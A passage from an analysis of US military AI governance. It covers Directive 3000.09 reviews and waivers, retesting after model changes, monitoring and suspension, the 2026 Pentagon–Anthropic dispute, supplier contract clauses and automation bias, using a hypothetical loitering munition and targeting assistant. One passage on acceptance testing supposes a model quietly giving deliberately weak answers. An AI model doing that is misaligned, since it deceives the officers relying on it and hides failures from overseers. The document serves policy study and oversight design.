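Example A needs both approvals, even with an abort link, because it attacks rather than defends. Its makers might try to avoid the review by having the operator select a specific group of tanks. Tan describes a brigade that launches a swarm at a formation seen by a reconnaissance aircraft 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have since scattered. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one. A tank travelling at 15 km/h can cross Example A's 5 km square in those 20 minutes, so a recogniser that attacks any tank it finds there is again selecting targets from a class, whichever tanks the operator meant.

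A change of setting can also move some weapons into a different category. The Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. According to Tan, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether to attack. Under the directive, commanders need specific approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. An army that unlocks an autonomous mode should therefore treat that change as seriously as a new purchase. The directive also calls for acquisition guidance that requires programmes to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding, which gives auditors a record to check.

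### What the officials must see

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve it before fielding. A working group that includes lawyers and the operational test office supports them. Horowitz stressed to reporters that the senior officials still make the final decision, according to Breaking Defense.

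At the earlier stage they mostly examine designs and plans. Before fielding, they must verify that these have worked.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations of the system, training and doctrine confirm this |
| Limits on an engagement | The weapon stays within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator | Realistic tests cover possible enemy actions |
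| People and objects that are not targets | Design and planned use account for the risk to them | Operators and commanders understand the weapon's limitations |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards and a monitoring regime are in place, and engineers have shown they can correct the software quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

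For Example A, the officials should ask at the earlier stage how a commander will judge what else may be in the square. Before fielding, they should watch commanders make that judgement in an exercise that includes ambulances and farm machinery the commanders have not been told about.

The directive requires stronger evidence where an unintended engagement would do more harm, but sets no figures. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't make clear what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is or who determines it. In effect, the three signatories determine this for weapons that go through the senior review. The criticism has more force for exempt weapons, because the service that wants the weapon largely decides for itself.

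It is hard to tell whether the review works. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The outlet inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon stayed quiet when asked repeatedly over several months how it was carrying out the revised process. Nobody outside government can therefore make the kind of before-and-after comparison of weapons for the senior review that GAO made for the operational test office.

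### Waivers and reports to Congress

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary may waive the senior review if any of the officials who would normally conduct it asks. The waiver covers only the senior approvals and the list of things to verify. The directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply.

Section 1061 of the U.S. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing any waiver under the directive or its successor. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long the waiver is expected to last. It must be unclassified, though the secretary may add a classified annex. The section also adds legal reviews to the reports Congress already receives on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

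A notice that arrives 30 days later can't prevent an attack in the meantime, and the section doesn't let Congress veto a waiver. Its wording may also leave a gap, because if the Barrier Removal Board set aside part of the directive under Hegseth's January strategy, officials could argue that this was not a waiver "under" the directive. Legislators could close the gap by requiring notice of any decision that excuses a weapon from the review, whatever its legal basis.

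Rewriting the directive so that fewer weapons need the review wouldn't count as a waiver, but since the 2024 defence act the Pentagon has also had to tell the same committees about any change to the directive within 30 days.

### A review for Example B

Example B doesn't go through senior review because it isn't a weapon, although it can influence far more strikes than a single loitering munition. In February 2026 an American strike hit a girls' school next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab, Iran. NDTV reported an estimated 120 children killed. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the military had listed the school as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says* reported in November that planning for the strike involved an AI targeting system. These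 reports don't establish that software picked the school, but Example B could make this sort of mistake, and a review that covers only munitions would do nothing to prevent it.

Senior officials review a weapon before fielding because the people who want it quickly may underestimate what could go wrong. That reason applies equally to Example B, an assistant that proposes 73,000 targets a year, even though its mistakes may not count as unintended engagements, the harm that the directive is meant to prevent.

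The service buying Example B can hold its own version of the review without waiting for a new directive. It can use most of the fielding column above unchanged, including the requirements to demonstrate human judgment, monitor the system and prove that engineers can correct the software quickly. The person who signs the approval should be from outside the programme and have the authority to refuse.

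*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the directive itself cover targeting software. It argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon already depends on who selects and engages targets, and that software directing drones can do both. It therefore proposes including any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That wording would cover software that launches strikes by itself, but probably not Example B, which has to wait for an officer. Elsewhere the paper says the directive would then cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include Example B. A drafter would have to choose between these versions, and only the broader one covers the software that armies already use for most of this work.

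### The overdue update

The White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September. No press report of a new version had appeared by early December, so any changes are not publicly known. The Pentagon sometimes revises important documents quietly. NDTV reported that it approved its new targeting doctrine in April 2026 without telling the public. Anyone applying the directive should check the department's directives website before relying on the 2023 text.

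The order worried Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and asked:

1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or the recommendations of AI decision-support systems?
2. Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries would use incidents to cost American forces their bases and overflight rights in allied countries?
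3. How is it balancing speed against the risk that adversaries will manipulate systems into causing such incidents?
4. What protects civilians in the countries that host American forces?
5. Does the Pentagon brief allies on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and how regularly?
6. Who is responsible for preventing and responding to civilian harm from these systems, and does the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group have its own staff for this?

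His questions about friendly fire and civilian harm include decision-support systems, which the directive doesn't cover. The questions would also make a good checklist for a programme office, because an ally that hosts Example A will probably ask most of them.

Others see good reasons for a revision. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology would be outdated within six months, which supports the annual review that the memorandum orders. Tan favours a narrow update to define how tightly a "specific target group" must be bounded and explain where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps belong. Horowitz told NOTUS he was less worried about changes to the directive because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress could usefully write a requirement for human judgment into law.

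The Senate's defence bill for 2027 attempted this. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported. According to NOTUS, the bill would:

- forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon;
- forbid it to use AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States;
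- forbid it to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment";
- make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons, and details of its AI safety tests, to Congress.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, was behind some of these provisions. The wording on planning attacks matters most for Example B because it applies whether or not the software is a weapon. But the bill doesn't define the judgment it requires, so an officer with 2.4 minutes per target might satisfy it.

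In June the bill had not reached the Senate floor. Congress had not settled the final act by early October, when National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* discussed another of its provisions. Programmes should still plan to report incidents, because they need the same information to find their own mistakes.

### What counts as a material change

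An approval covers a particular system for a particular use. Under Directive 3000.09, a modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" and so fall outside the earlier approval. The directive doesn't define "substantially". Applied to the two examples, and extended to software that only advises, the idea looks like this:

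| What changed | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Engineers retrain Example A's recogniser | Repeat the tests in every approved condition; seek a new review if its behaviour leaves the approved range |
| Data | Example B begins to read an ally's translated reports | Test on those reports before officers may act on the results |
| Prompts | The supplier rewrites Example B's standing instructions | Rerun a fixed set of reports and reworded requests |
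| Theatre | Example A moves from desert to farmland | Run new tests, then renew the legal and senior approvals |
| Enemy tactics | The enemy starts parking tanks beside buses | Narrow the operating limits at once, and test against the new tactic |

The table is stricter than the directive about when a weapon needs a new senior review. The directive requires one only for modified weapons, so the army could send an unchanged Example A to farmland without one. Commanders must still use the weapon in line with its testing and approval, but that protects the farmers only if the approval specified the desert. Approvers should therefore list the permitted terrain, season and targets in the approval.

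The directive's rules for tests after fielding have a similar weakness. They call for extra tests when software gains a new "operating state", such as a new mode. A retrained recogniser may attack different vehicles while keeping the same modes of searching, attacking and returning, so testers who check only for new modes will miss the change.

Sending every update to three senior Pentagon officials would be unworkable, and could keep a known fault in service until they found time to meet. The directive also requires that engineers be able to correct unintended behaviour quickly. Approvers can allow quick fixes and still keep oversight by authorising a range of changes in advance. They could, for instance, let Example A's makers retrain it on new paint schemes, provided that no error rate rises above its limit in any approved condition and that independent testers confirm the result.

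Testers should compare each version with the one that officials approved, as well as with its immediate predecessor. If each of ten updates raises the error rate by 5 per cent of its current value, no single increase looks substantial, but the last version's error rate is about 63 per cent higher than the approved version's (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

### Monitoring and the power to suspend

Kwik proposes iterative assessment, in which an army must keep earning approval for a system. The army looks for early signs of trouble in the field, works out the cause, changes the system or its limits, and assesses it again. In his hypothetical drone case, an army that collected reports from all its platoons could connect the killings to one clothing pattern. It could then ground the drones in the affected region while engineers worked on the recogniser, and keep flying them elsewhere.

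Renewing approval after changes depends on monitoring, which the senior review makes a condition of fielding. Other AI projects have weaker obligations. KJZZ reported that three of the ten officials in GAO's October survey didn't know whether their projects would have continuous monitoring after deployment. A 2021 Pentagon memo encourages monitoring, but GAO's Alissa Czyz pointed out that a memo doesn't have the authority of a department instruction. The division that helps teach the memo's principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

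Monitors also need to decide in advance what result will make them act. Suppose officials approved Example A on the basis that it attacks civilians no more than 0.1 per cent of the time. In its first 200 attacks, the expected number of such mistakes is at most 0.2. At exactly the permitted rate *p* = 0.001, the chance of two or more is

1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰ − 200p(1 − p)¹⁹⁹ ≈ 1.7%

If the approved figure is right, the chance of at least one mistake is about 18 per cent, so one mistake could easily be bad luck. Two would be strong evidence that the figure is wrong, or that the army is using the munition somewhere the tests didn't cover. A sensible rule would be to investigate after the first mistake and suspend use after the second, or sooner if the investigation finds a reason to. The army will undercount mistakes if it doesn't investigate every strike.

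Somebody must have the authority to suspend the system. The directive requires a way to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but it doesn't specify who may suspend every copy. A unit commander should be able to stop using the system immediately. An official outside the programme should be able to suspend the system across the force, and only the people who approved it should be able to restore it, after seeing evidence that the problem has been corrected.

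If suspension is easy, however, adversaries could deliberately trigger incidents to get a weapon they fear suspended. Gallego's letter warns that they might use the same tactic to get American forces expelled from allied territory. The official can limit this risk by suspending the system only in the conditions that caused the incident, if investigators know what those were. If they don't, a wider suspension is safer, unless the weapon is defending people who would have no other protection.

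### Records for an investigation

The findings on the Minab strike had still not been released in November 2026, when the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, declined to comment on the strike. He said the military relied less on AI to develop targets than on intelligence reports, satellite images and other human work. But NOTUS cited reports that Anthropic's Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war. Both accounts could be true if the software mostly sorted or scheduled targets that people had found. Only detailed records could show what it contributed to any one strike.

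Who is to blame for a mistaken strike on a school depends on how the mistake happened. If a database still listed the school as a barracks, investigators should question the people who maintained it and those who let the software use old entries without showing their age. If the software misread an accurate entry, they should examine its tests and question whoever accepted its error rate. If the screen displayed a warning but the officer had two minutes and 60 other targets waiting, they should also consider the officer's workload.

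For each nomination, Example B should therefore record:

- the reports and database entries it used, with their dates;
- the model version, the standing instructions and the officer's request;
- what the officer saw, including any warnings;
- how long the officer spent on it, who approved it, and what anyone changed afterwards.

Pentagon software teams must already keep a record of models and datasets in an evidence package, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This record can help investigators reconstruct a product, but it doesn't show what an officer saw before a strike. Investigators also need the approval file, with the operating limits, the accepted error rates and any waiver, to find out whether the officer used the system as its approvers intended.

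The army should store these records where neither the supplier nor the unit that carried out the strike can alter them. Investigators should be able to run the same version of Example B on the same reports, with the same request, and compare its answer with the one the officer received. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so investigators may need to run it many times. If Example B nominates the school in 40 of 100 runs, the fault is probably in the system or its data, and every headquarters that uses that version needs to know before its next shift.

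## Agreeing with the supplier who controls the system

Investigators can rerun the version of Example B that nominated a school only if the army still has a copy, which depends on its contract with the supplier. The contract has to keep the state in command of its weapons while making use of the supplier's knowledge, and these aims easily conflict. The state's commanders answer for how the weapons are used and can't plan a war that depends on a company's consent. But the supplier trained the model, has seen it fail for other customers, and often knows best where it will fail next.

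Makers of older weapons, such as shells, rarely had any power over them after delivery. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can alter it or switch it off at any time. Even if the army runs the model itself, the supplier's training has already influenced which requests it will refuse.

### Limits of reliability and limits of conscience

A supplier may forbid a use because the model can't do the job reliably, or because the supplier thinks the job is wrong. Testers can check the model's reliability, but their results won't resolve a moral objection.

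A buyer can tell which kind of limit it faces by asking what evidence would persuade the supplier to lift it. Suppose Example B's supplier forbids strikes on nominations that no officer has approved, because too many nominations lack support in the cited report. The supplier should be able to name the error rate at which it would reconsider. If it also forbids using the assistant to track domestic protesters, and would even if the assistant never made a mistake, that limit is a matter of conscience.

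If the supplier restricts a use because the system isn't reliable enough for it, the system's operating limits should include that restriction and the evidence for it. The government may decide to exceed the limit, but whoever makes that decision should accept the risk in writing. If the supplier objects to a use on grounds of conscience, the parties should settle that limit before they sign the contract, while the supplier can still refuse the sale and the government can still buy elsewhere. Officers should know about both kinds of limit before an operation begins.

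Suppliers can disguise a moral objection as a technical one, and buyers can dismiss a technical warning as ideology. Requiring the supplier to give error rates and test conditions makes both harder.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Both kinds of limit were at issue in the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude. The fullest public account of the negotiations is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, in March 2025. That July it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and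 lethal autonomous warfare".

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth's AI strategy made "any lawful use" a required term in all the Pentagon's contracts for AI services.

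Anthropic gave reasons of both kinds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Testers could check whether it does. Anthropic also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better performance would not resolve that objection and might strengthen it. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier.

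The Pentagon's case came mainly from Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering and its negotiator. He objected to private terms that restricted the military more than the law does. He warned that a hostile supplier could disable or alter a model during a war. He also thought Anthropic wanted a role in operational decisions. He based this on a December 2025 meeting in which, by his account, the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for any exception to its limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy. Still, a commander has good reason to reject an arrangement that requires calling a company during a battle, and the parties could have avoided the need for such calls by agreeing on the exceptions in advance.

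Anthropic added to the distrust when it asked about the use of Claude in the operation against the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the court, the Pentagon had already demanded in autumn 2025, before the operation, that Anthropic allow Claude to be used for "all lawful purposes", so the inquiry can at most have hardened the Pentagon's position. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* instead reports that the inquiry led the Pentagon to ask AI companies for these terms.

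Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since there is little reason to compel a company to supply its product if the company is too dangerous to use.

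Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that this ban had no basis in statute. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

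### Two statutes and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two statutes with different definitions of a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 supply chain security act |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
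| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that § 3252 targets hidden sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that the designation violated the First Amendment because it was retaliation for the company's public criticism. The Pentagon had also skipped safeguards, such as telling Congress which milder measures it had considered. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI suppliers.

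The undisputed technical evidence weakened the Pentagon's claim about wartime interference. Once Claude Gov is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. A new model has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each model before approving it. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions in his second declaration.

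The appeals court in Washington took a broader view of risk. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It also cited past refusals that Anthropic had since resolved, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In one of these, in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

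Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Buyers may not discover a trained refusal until an officer needs the answer, so the majority identified a real problem, but every major developer trains its models to refuse something. Anthropic argues that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two judges at the May hearing suggested the exclusion could be justified by the unpredictability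 of AI tools and the government's distrust of the supplier. The government had conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, so unpredictability doesn't distinguish Anthropic from its rivals, and distrust is the only one of the two reasons left. A buyer may reasonably care about trust, but it can't replace testing, because a trusted supplier's model can also refuse or fail.

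By late November 2026 the dispute was still open. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. An injunction still blocks the designation under § 3252, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

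Neither side has softened its position in public. According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. These restrictions go beyond the two uses over which, according to the San Francisco court, the negotiations had failed.

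### What "all lawful uses" leaves out

Within hours of the break, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal that lacked the constraints Anthropic had sought. Google and Elon Musk's xAI also agreed to supply models for GenAI.mil. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers "have never raised" its concerns, though he said so while bargaining.

OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it to his staff as "safety theater", but he runs a competitor that had just lost the Pentagon's business, so his opinion is weak evidence of how well it works. A safety layer generally uses software to enforce limits, whereas a contract relies on the user's promise not to do forbidden things that the model can still do. But the software may block a legitimate request at a critical moment. A company that accepts "all lawful uses" and builds in refusals could therefore interfere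 more with operations than one that insists on two written exceptions.

The phrase "all lawful uses" also settles only who decides, not what works. Using Example B to nominate targets from reports in an untested language might be lawful, but it would be reckless if nobody knew the error rate. It might also breach the duty to verify targets. A buyer who obtains "all lawful uses" still needs the supplier to disclose which of those uses the model performs badly.

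### NSPM-11's supplier clauses

The presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, bars suppliers and other outside parties from having the power to disable, degrade or materially modify a national security AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. It also provides for terminating contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act contrary to its policy.

The ban concerns what the supplier is able to do, so a promise not to do it may not be enough. If Example B runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can switch it off even if the contract forbids it. The safest arrangement is for the army to run its own copy, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov, but then the supplier can't see the model's mistakes unless the army reports them.

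A safety update also modifies the system, so the supplier can't install a material fix without approval. Suppose a fault makes 2 per cent of Example B's nominations point to civilian sites. At 200 nominations a day, officers would receive four faulty ones daily, or 40 during a ten-day approval process. Letting the supplier install the fix immediately would expose officers to a version only the supplier has tested. The army can avoid both dangers by pausing the assistant, or the affected type of nomination, while testers examine the fix.

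These clauses allow a supplier to warn the government about a dangerous fault, and the contract should require it to. The warning has to reach an official who can suspend the system at any hour. If that official ignores it, the supplier can write to someone more senior or decline to renew the contract, but it can't turn the system off. That restriction is easy to defend for a gun protecting a ship under attack, but less so for an assistant that may be nominating families' houses as targets. The supplier should therefore also have a right to warn someone outside the programme, such as the department's inspector general.

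The termination clause could discourage suppliers from giving warnings. A supplier that twice advises against a use the Pentagon wants may worry that officials will count this as repeated conduct contrary to policy. The contract should state that honest safety reports and requests for tighter operating limits don't count as such conduct. It should also specify how long the supplier must keep providing security fixes, because it is unclear whether letting a system become outdated counts as "degrading" it.

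These clauses protect American agencies. If Britain bought Example B from an American company, it would need its own guarantee that neither the company nor the US government could withdraw the assistant during a war.

### The government contractor defence

A contract also affects who pays when a system fails. In 1983 David Boyle, a US Marine helicopter pilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast but drowned inside the aircraft. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if:

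1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew of and the United States did not.

The Court reasoned that officials must sometimes trade safety against combat performance, and that lawsuits against contractors would let juries second-guess those choices. It added the duty to warn because contractors would otherwise gain by keeping quiet about risks.

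"Reasonably precise specifications" are hard to provide for a general-purpose model. The Court gave the example of an officer who orders stock helicopters by model number. If their hatches happen to open outwards, the government has made no real decision about the hatches. Ordering the latest version of a language model is similar. Officials can approve error rates for Example B, but nobody in government chose the billions of numbers that make it misread a report, and the supplier may not be able to identify the feature that caused the mistake. Later courts have also required a genuine review. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), a federal appeals court held that a rubber stamp was not enough.

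The other conditions create difficulties too. If the specification allows Example B to nominate civilian sites at a rate of 0.1 per cent, one wrong nomination doesn't show that the system failed to conform. And because the duty to warn covers only dangers the supplier knows about, a supplier might be safer in court if it never looked for them. The army can counter this by requiring and paying for tests that look for these dangers.

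An "all lawful uses" clause could even help the supplier. If a company warns in writing that its model is unfit for a task, and officials still insist on removing the restriction, the company can argue that the government made that choice knowingly.

Claims by people harmed abroad may fail first under a different rule. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims because they arose from combat. A claim by a family whose house Example B had nominated would probably fail for the same reason. The contract may therefore be the only way to make the supplier bear any of the cost.

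### A contract for Example B

Each clause in the table follows from a purpose, and the time limits are invented.

| Purpose | Clause | Application to Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Use what the supplier knows | Disclosure of known failures | The supplier lists known errors and trained refusals before delivery, and reports dangerous new faults within four hours |
| Keep force under command | No outside control | The army runs the assistant on its own computers, and the supplier has no means of altering it or switching it off |
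| Field what testers tested | Notice and approval of updates | The supplier gives 30 days' notice of ordinary updates; urgent fixes go to testers at once, and to officers only after approval |
| Stop the seller from grading itself | Access for testers | Independent testers may examine the model, its standing instructions and its training records, and report without the supplier's consent |
| Learn from mistakes | Incident data | The army returns failed cases with secrets removed; the supplier investigates them and may not use them in other products |
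| Keep operating, and allow investigations | Right to keep or revert to a version | The army holds the last three approved versions and may run them for two years after the contract ends |
| Settle moral objections before a war | Closed list of excluded uses | The supplier can't add exclusions later, but may leave after giving 180 days' notice and supplying the assistant until then |
| Make each side careful about what it controls | Allocation of losses | Each side pays for the risks it hid, created or chose to accept |

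The supplier should pay for harm from faults it concealed or changes it made without approval. If the assistant exceeds its agreed error rates, the supplier should repair it at its own expense and refund part of the price. The government should bear the losses if it ignores a written warning, uses the assistant outside its operating limits, or suffers errors within the rate it accepted. The government should also compensate injured civilians promptly and recover the supplier's share afterwards, so that civilians don't have to wait for a dispute over liability to be settled.

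Responsibility is harder to assign for faults that neither side could have found. If suppliers had to accept unlimited liability for them, many would refuse to sell or charge far more. The government could accept liability for the harm while the supplier pays for the repair, which still gives the supplier a reason to prevent the fault.

Testers need to check for refusals separately. Before accepting a version, they can send Example B 1,000 legitimate requests of the kinds its officers will make and count how many it refuses. Refusals should be explicit, because an officer can work around a refusal but may not notice a deliberately weak answer. This would address the appeals court's worry about built-in restrictions without anyone having to judge the supplier's motives.

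Suppose the supplier discovers, six days after an update, that the new version sometimes misreads an ally's abbreviation for "clinic" as "command post". The supplier calls the army's duty official, who pauses nominations based on that ally's reports. The army checks that the previous version doesn't have the same fault, then returns to it while testers examine the repair.

By then the assistant has made 1,200 nominations, and checking them all would take an analyst 1,200 hours at an hour each. The army should therefore search its records for nominations that used the ally's reports, hold any strikes based on them that have not yet taken place, and check those nominations first.

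## Designing the human decision so that it serves its purpose

In the example of the misread abbreviation, officers could reject any nomination, but in six days of using the faulty version none of them noticed that some of the "command posts" were clinics. How well people use that power depends heavily on when they are asked to decide, how long they have and what evidence they can see, all of which the army settles when it designs their job.

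### Where to put the decision

A person can make decisions about a strike at four points, and each suits different purposes.

| Where the person decides | Purposes it serves best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the target type, area and duration beforehand | Making the legal judgements; keeping force under command; giving someone to hold responsible | The commander can't see who arrives later |
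| Approving each strike | Catching errors; respecting the people targeted; slowing action down; public and allied trust | It needs time, outside evidence and, for a weapon in flight, a working link |
| Supervising, with power to stop | Halting attacks when orders or the scene change | If the supervisor looks away, the attack goes ahead |
| Reviewing afterwards | Finding patterns of error; assigning responsibility fairly | It comes too late for anyone already hit |

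Approval and supervision can use the same screen and the same officer, but they differ in what happens if the officer does nothing. If the officer gets distracted, strikes that need approval wait, while strikes that are only supervised go ahead.

Jamming or a very fast attack can make live supervision impossible. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory point out that there may also be more machines than people to watch them, or more information than anyone can take in. They argue that control may then have to come earlier, through limits on where and when the system may operate and what it may do, and through preset conditions for breaking off. Whoever sets those limits has to think through the legal and moral problems in advance.

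A Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026 may have been a weapon of this kind. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, it carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded it had guided itself. If they were right, nobody could have called it off after launch.

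For Example A, the main decision also belongs before launch. The abort link adds some supervision, and the sample requirements give the operator 7 seconds to use it. One person can manage that for one munition. But if an operator watches 20 munitions, and each attacks once at a random moment in the half hour, the alert for roughly one attack in seven would overlap with another alert. Real attacks would overlap more often, because tanks travel in groups. The army should limit how many munitions one operator watches, and the commander shouldn't order a launch that would be lawful only if the link works.

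With Example B, an officer should approve each nomination, because there is usually time to do so. The commander should still set the permitted target types and the excluded areas beforehand. A different officer should watch the whole queue for sudden clusters, which someone checking one building at a time can't see. Afterwards, reviewers should examine a sample of the strikes and a sample of the rejections.

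A NATO research team whose work Boardman and McNeish describe identified six things that affect how much control a person has:

- freedom to choose among the possible actions;
- the ability to change what the system does;
- time to decide and intervene;
- an understanding of the situation;
- an understanding of the system;
- the ability to predict how it will behave.

The team treats all six as matters of degree. A bigger reject button in Example B would do little to help an officer who lacks time and understanding.

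### How well people check machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without adequate checking. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, describes an experiment in which students performed a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges. Some students had only the gauges, which were always correct. Others also had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention and told them what to do. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes failed to announce an event or gave a wrong instruction.

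Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with about 3 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges in front of them contradicted it.

An officer using Example B could make either mistake, by approving a house that the assistant labels a command post or by overlooking a nearby school that the assistant doesn't mention. Officers have more training than students in a laboratory and more reason to care, but in later experiments by the same researchers, training about automation bias reduced only the number of wrong instructions people followed, not the number of events they missed. Crews of two did no better than people working alone. Making people accountable for their accuracy reduced both kinds of error.

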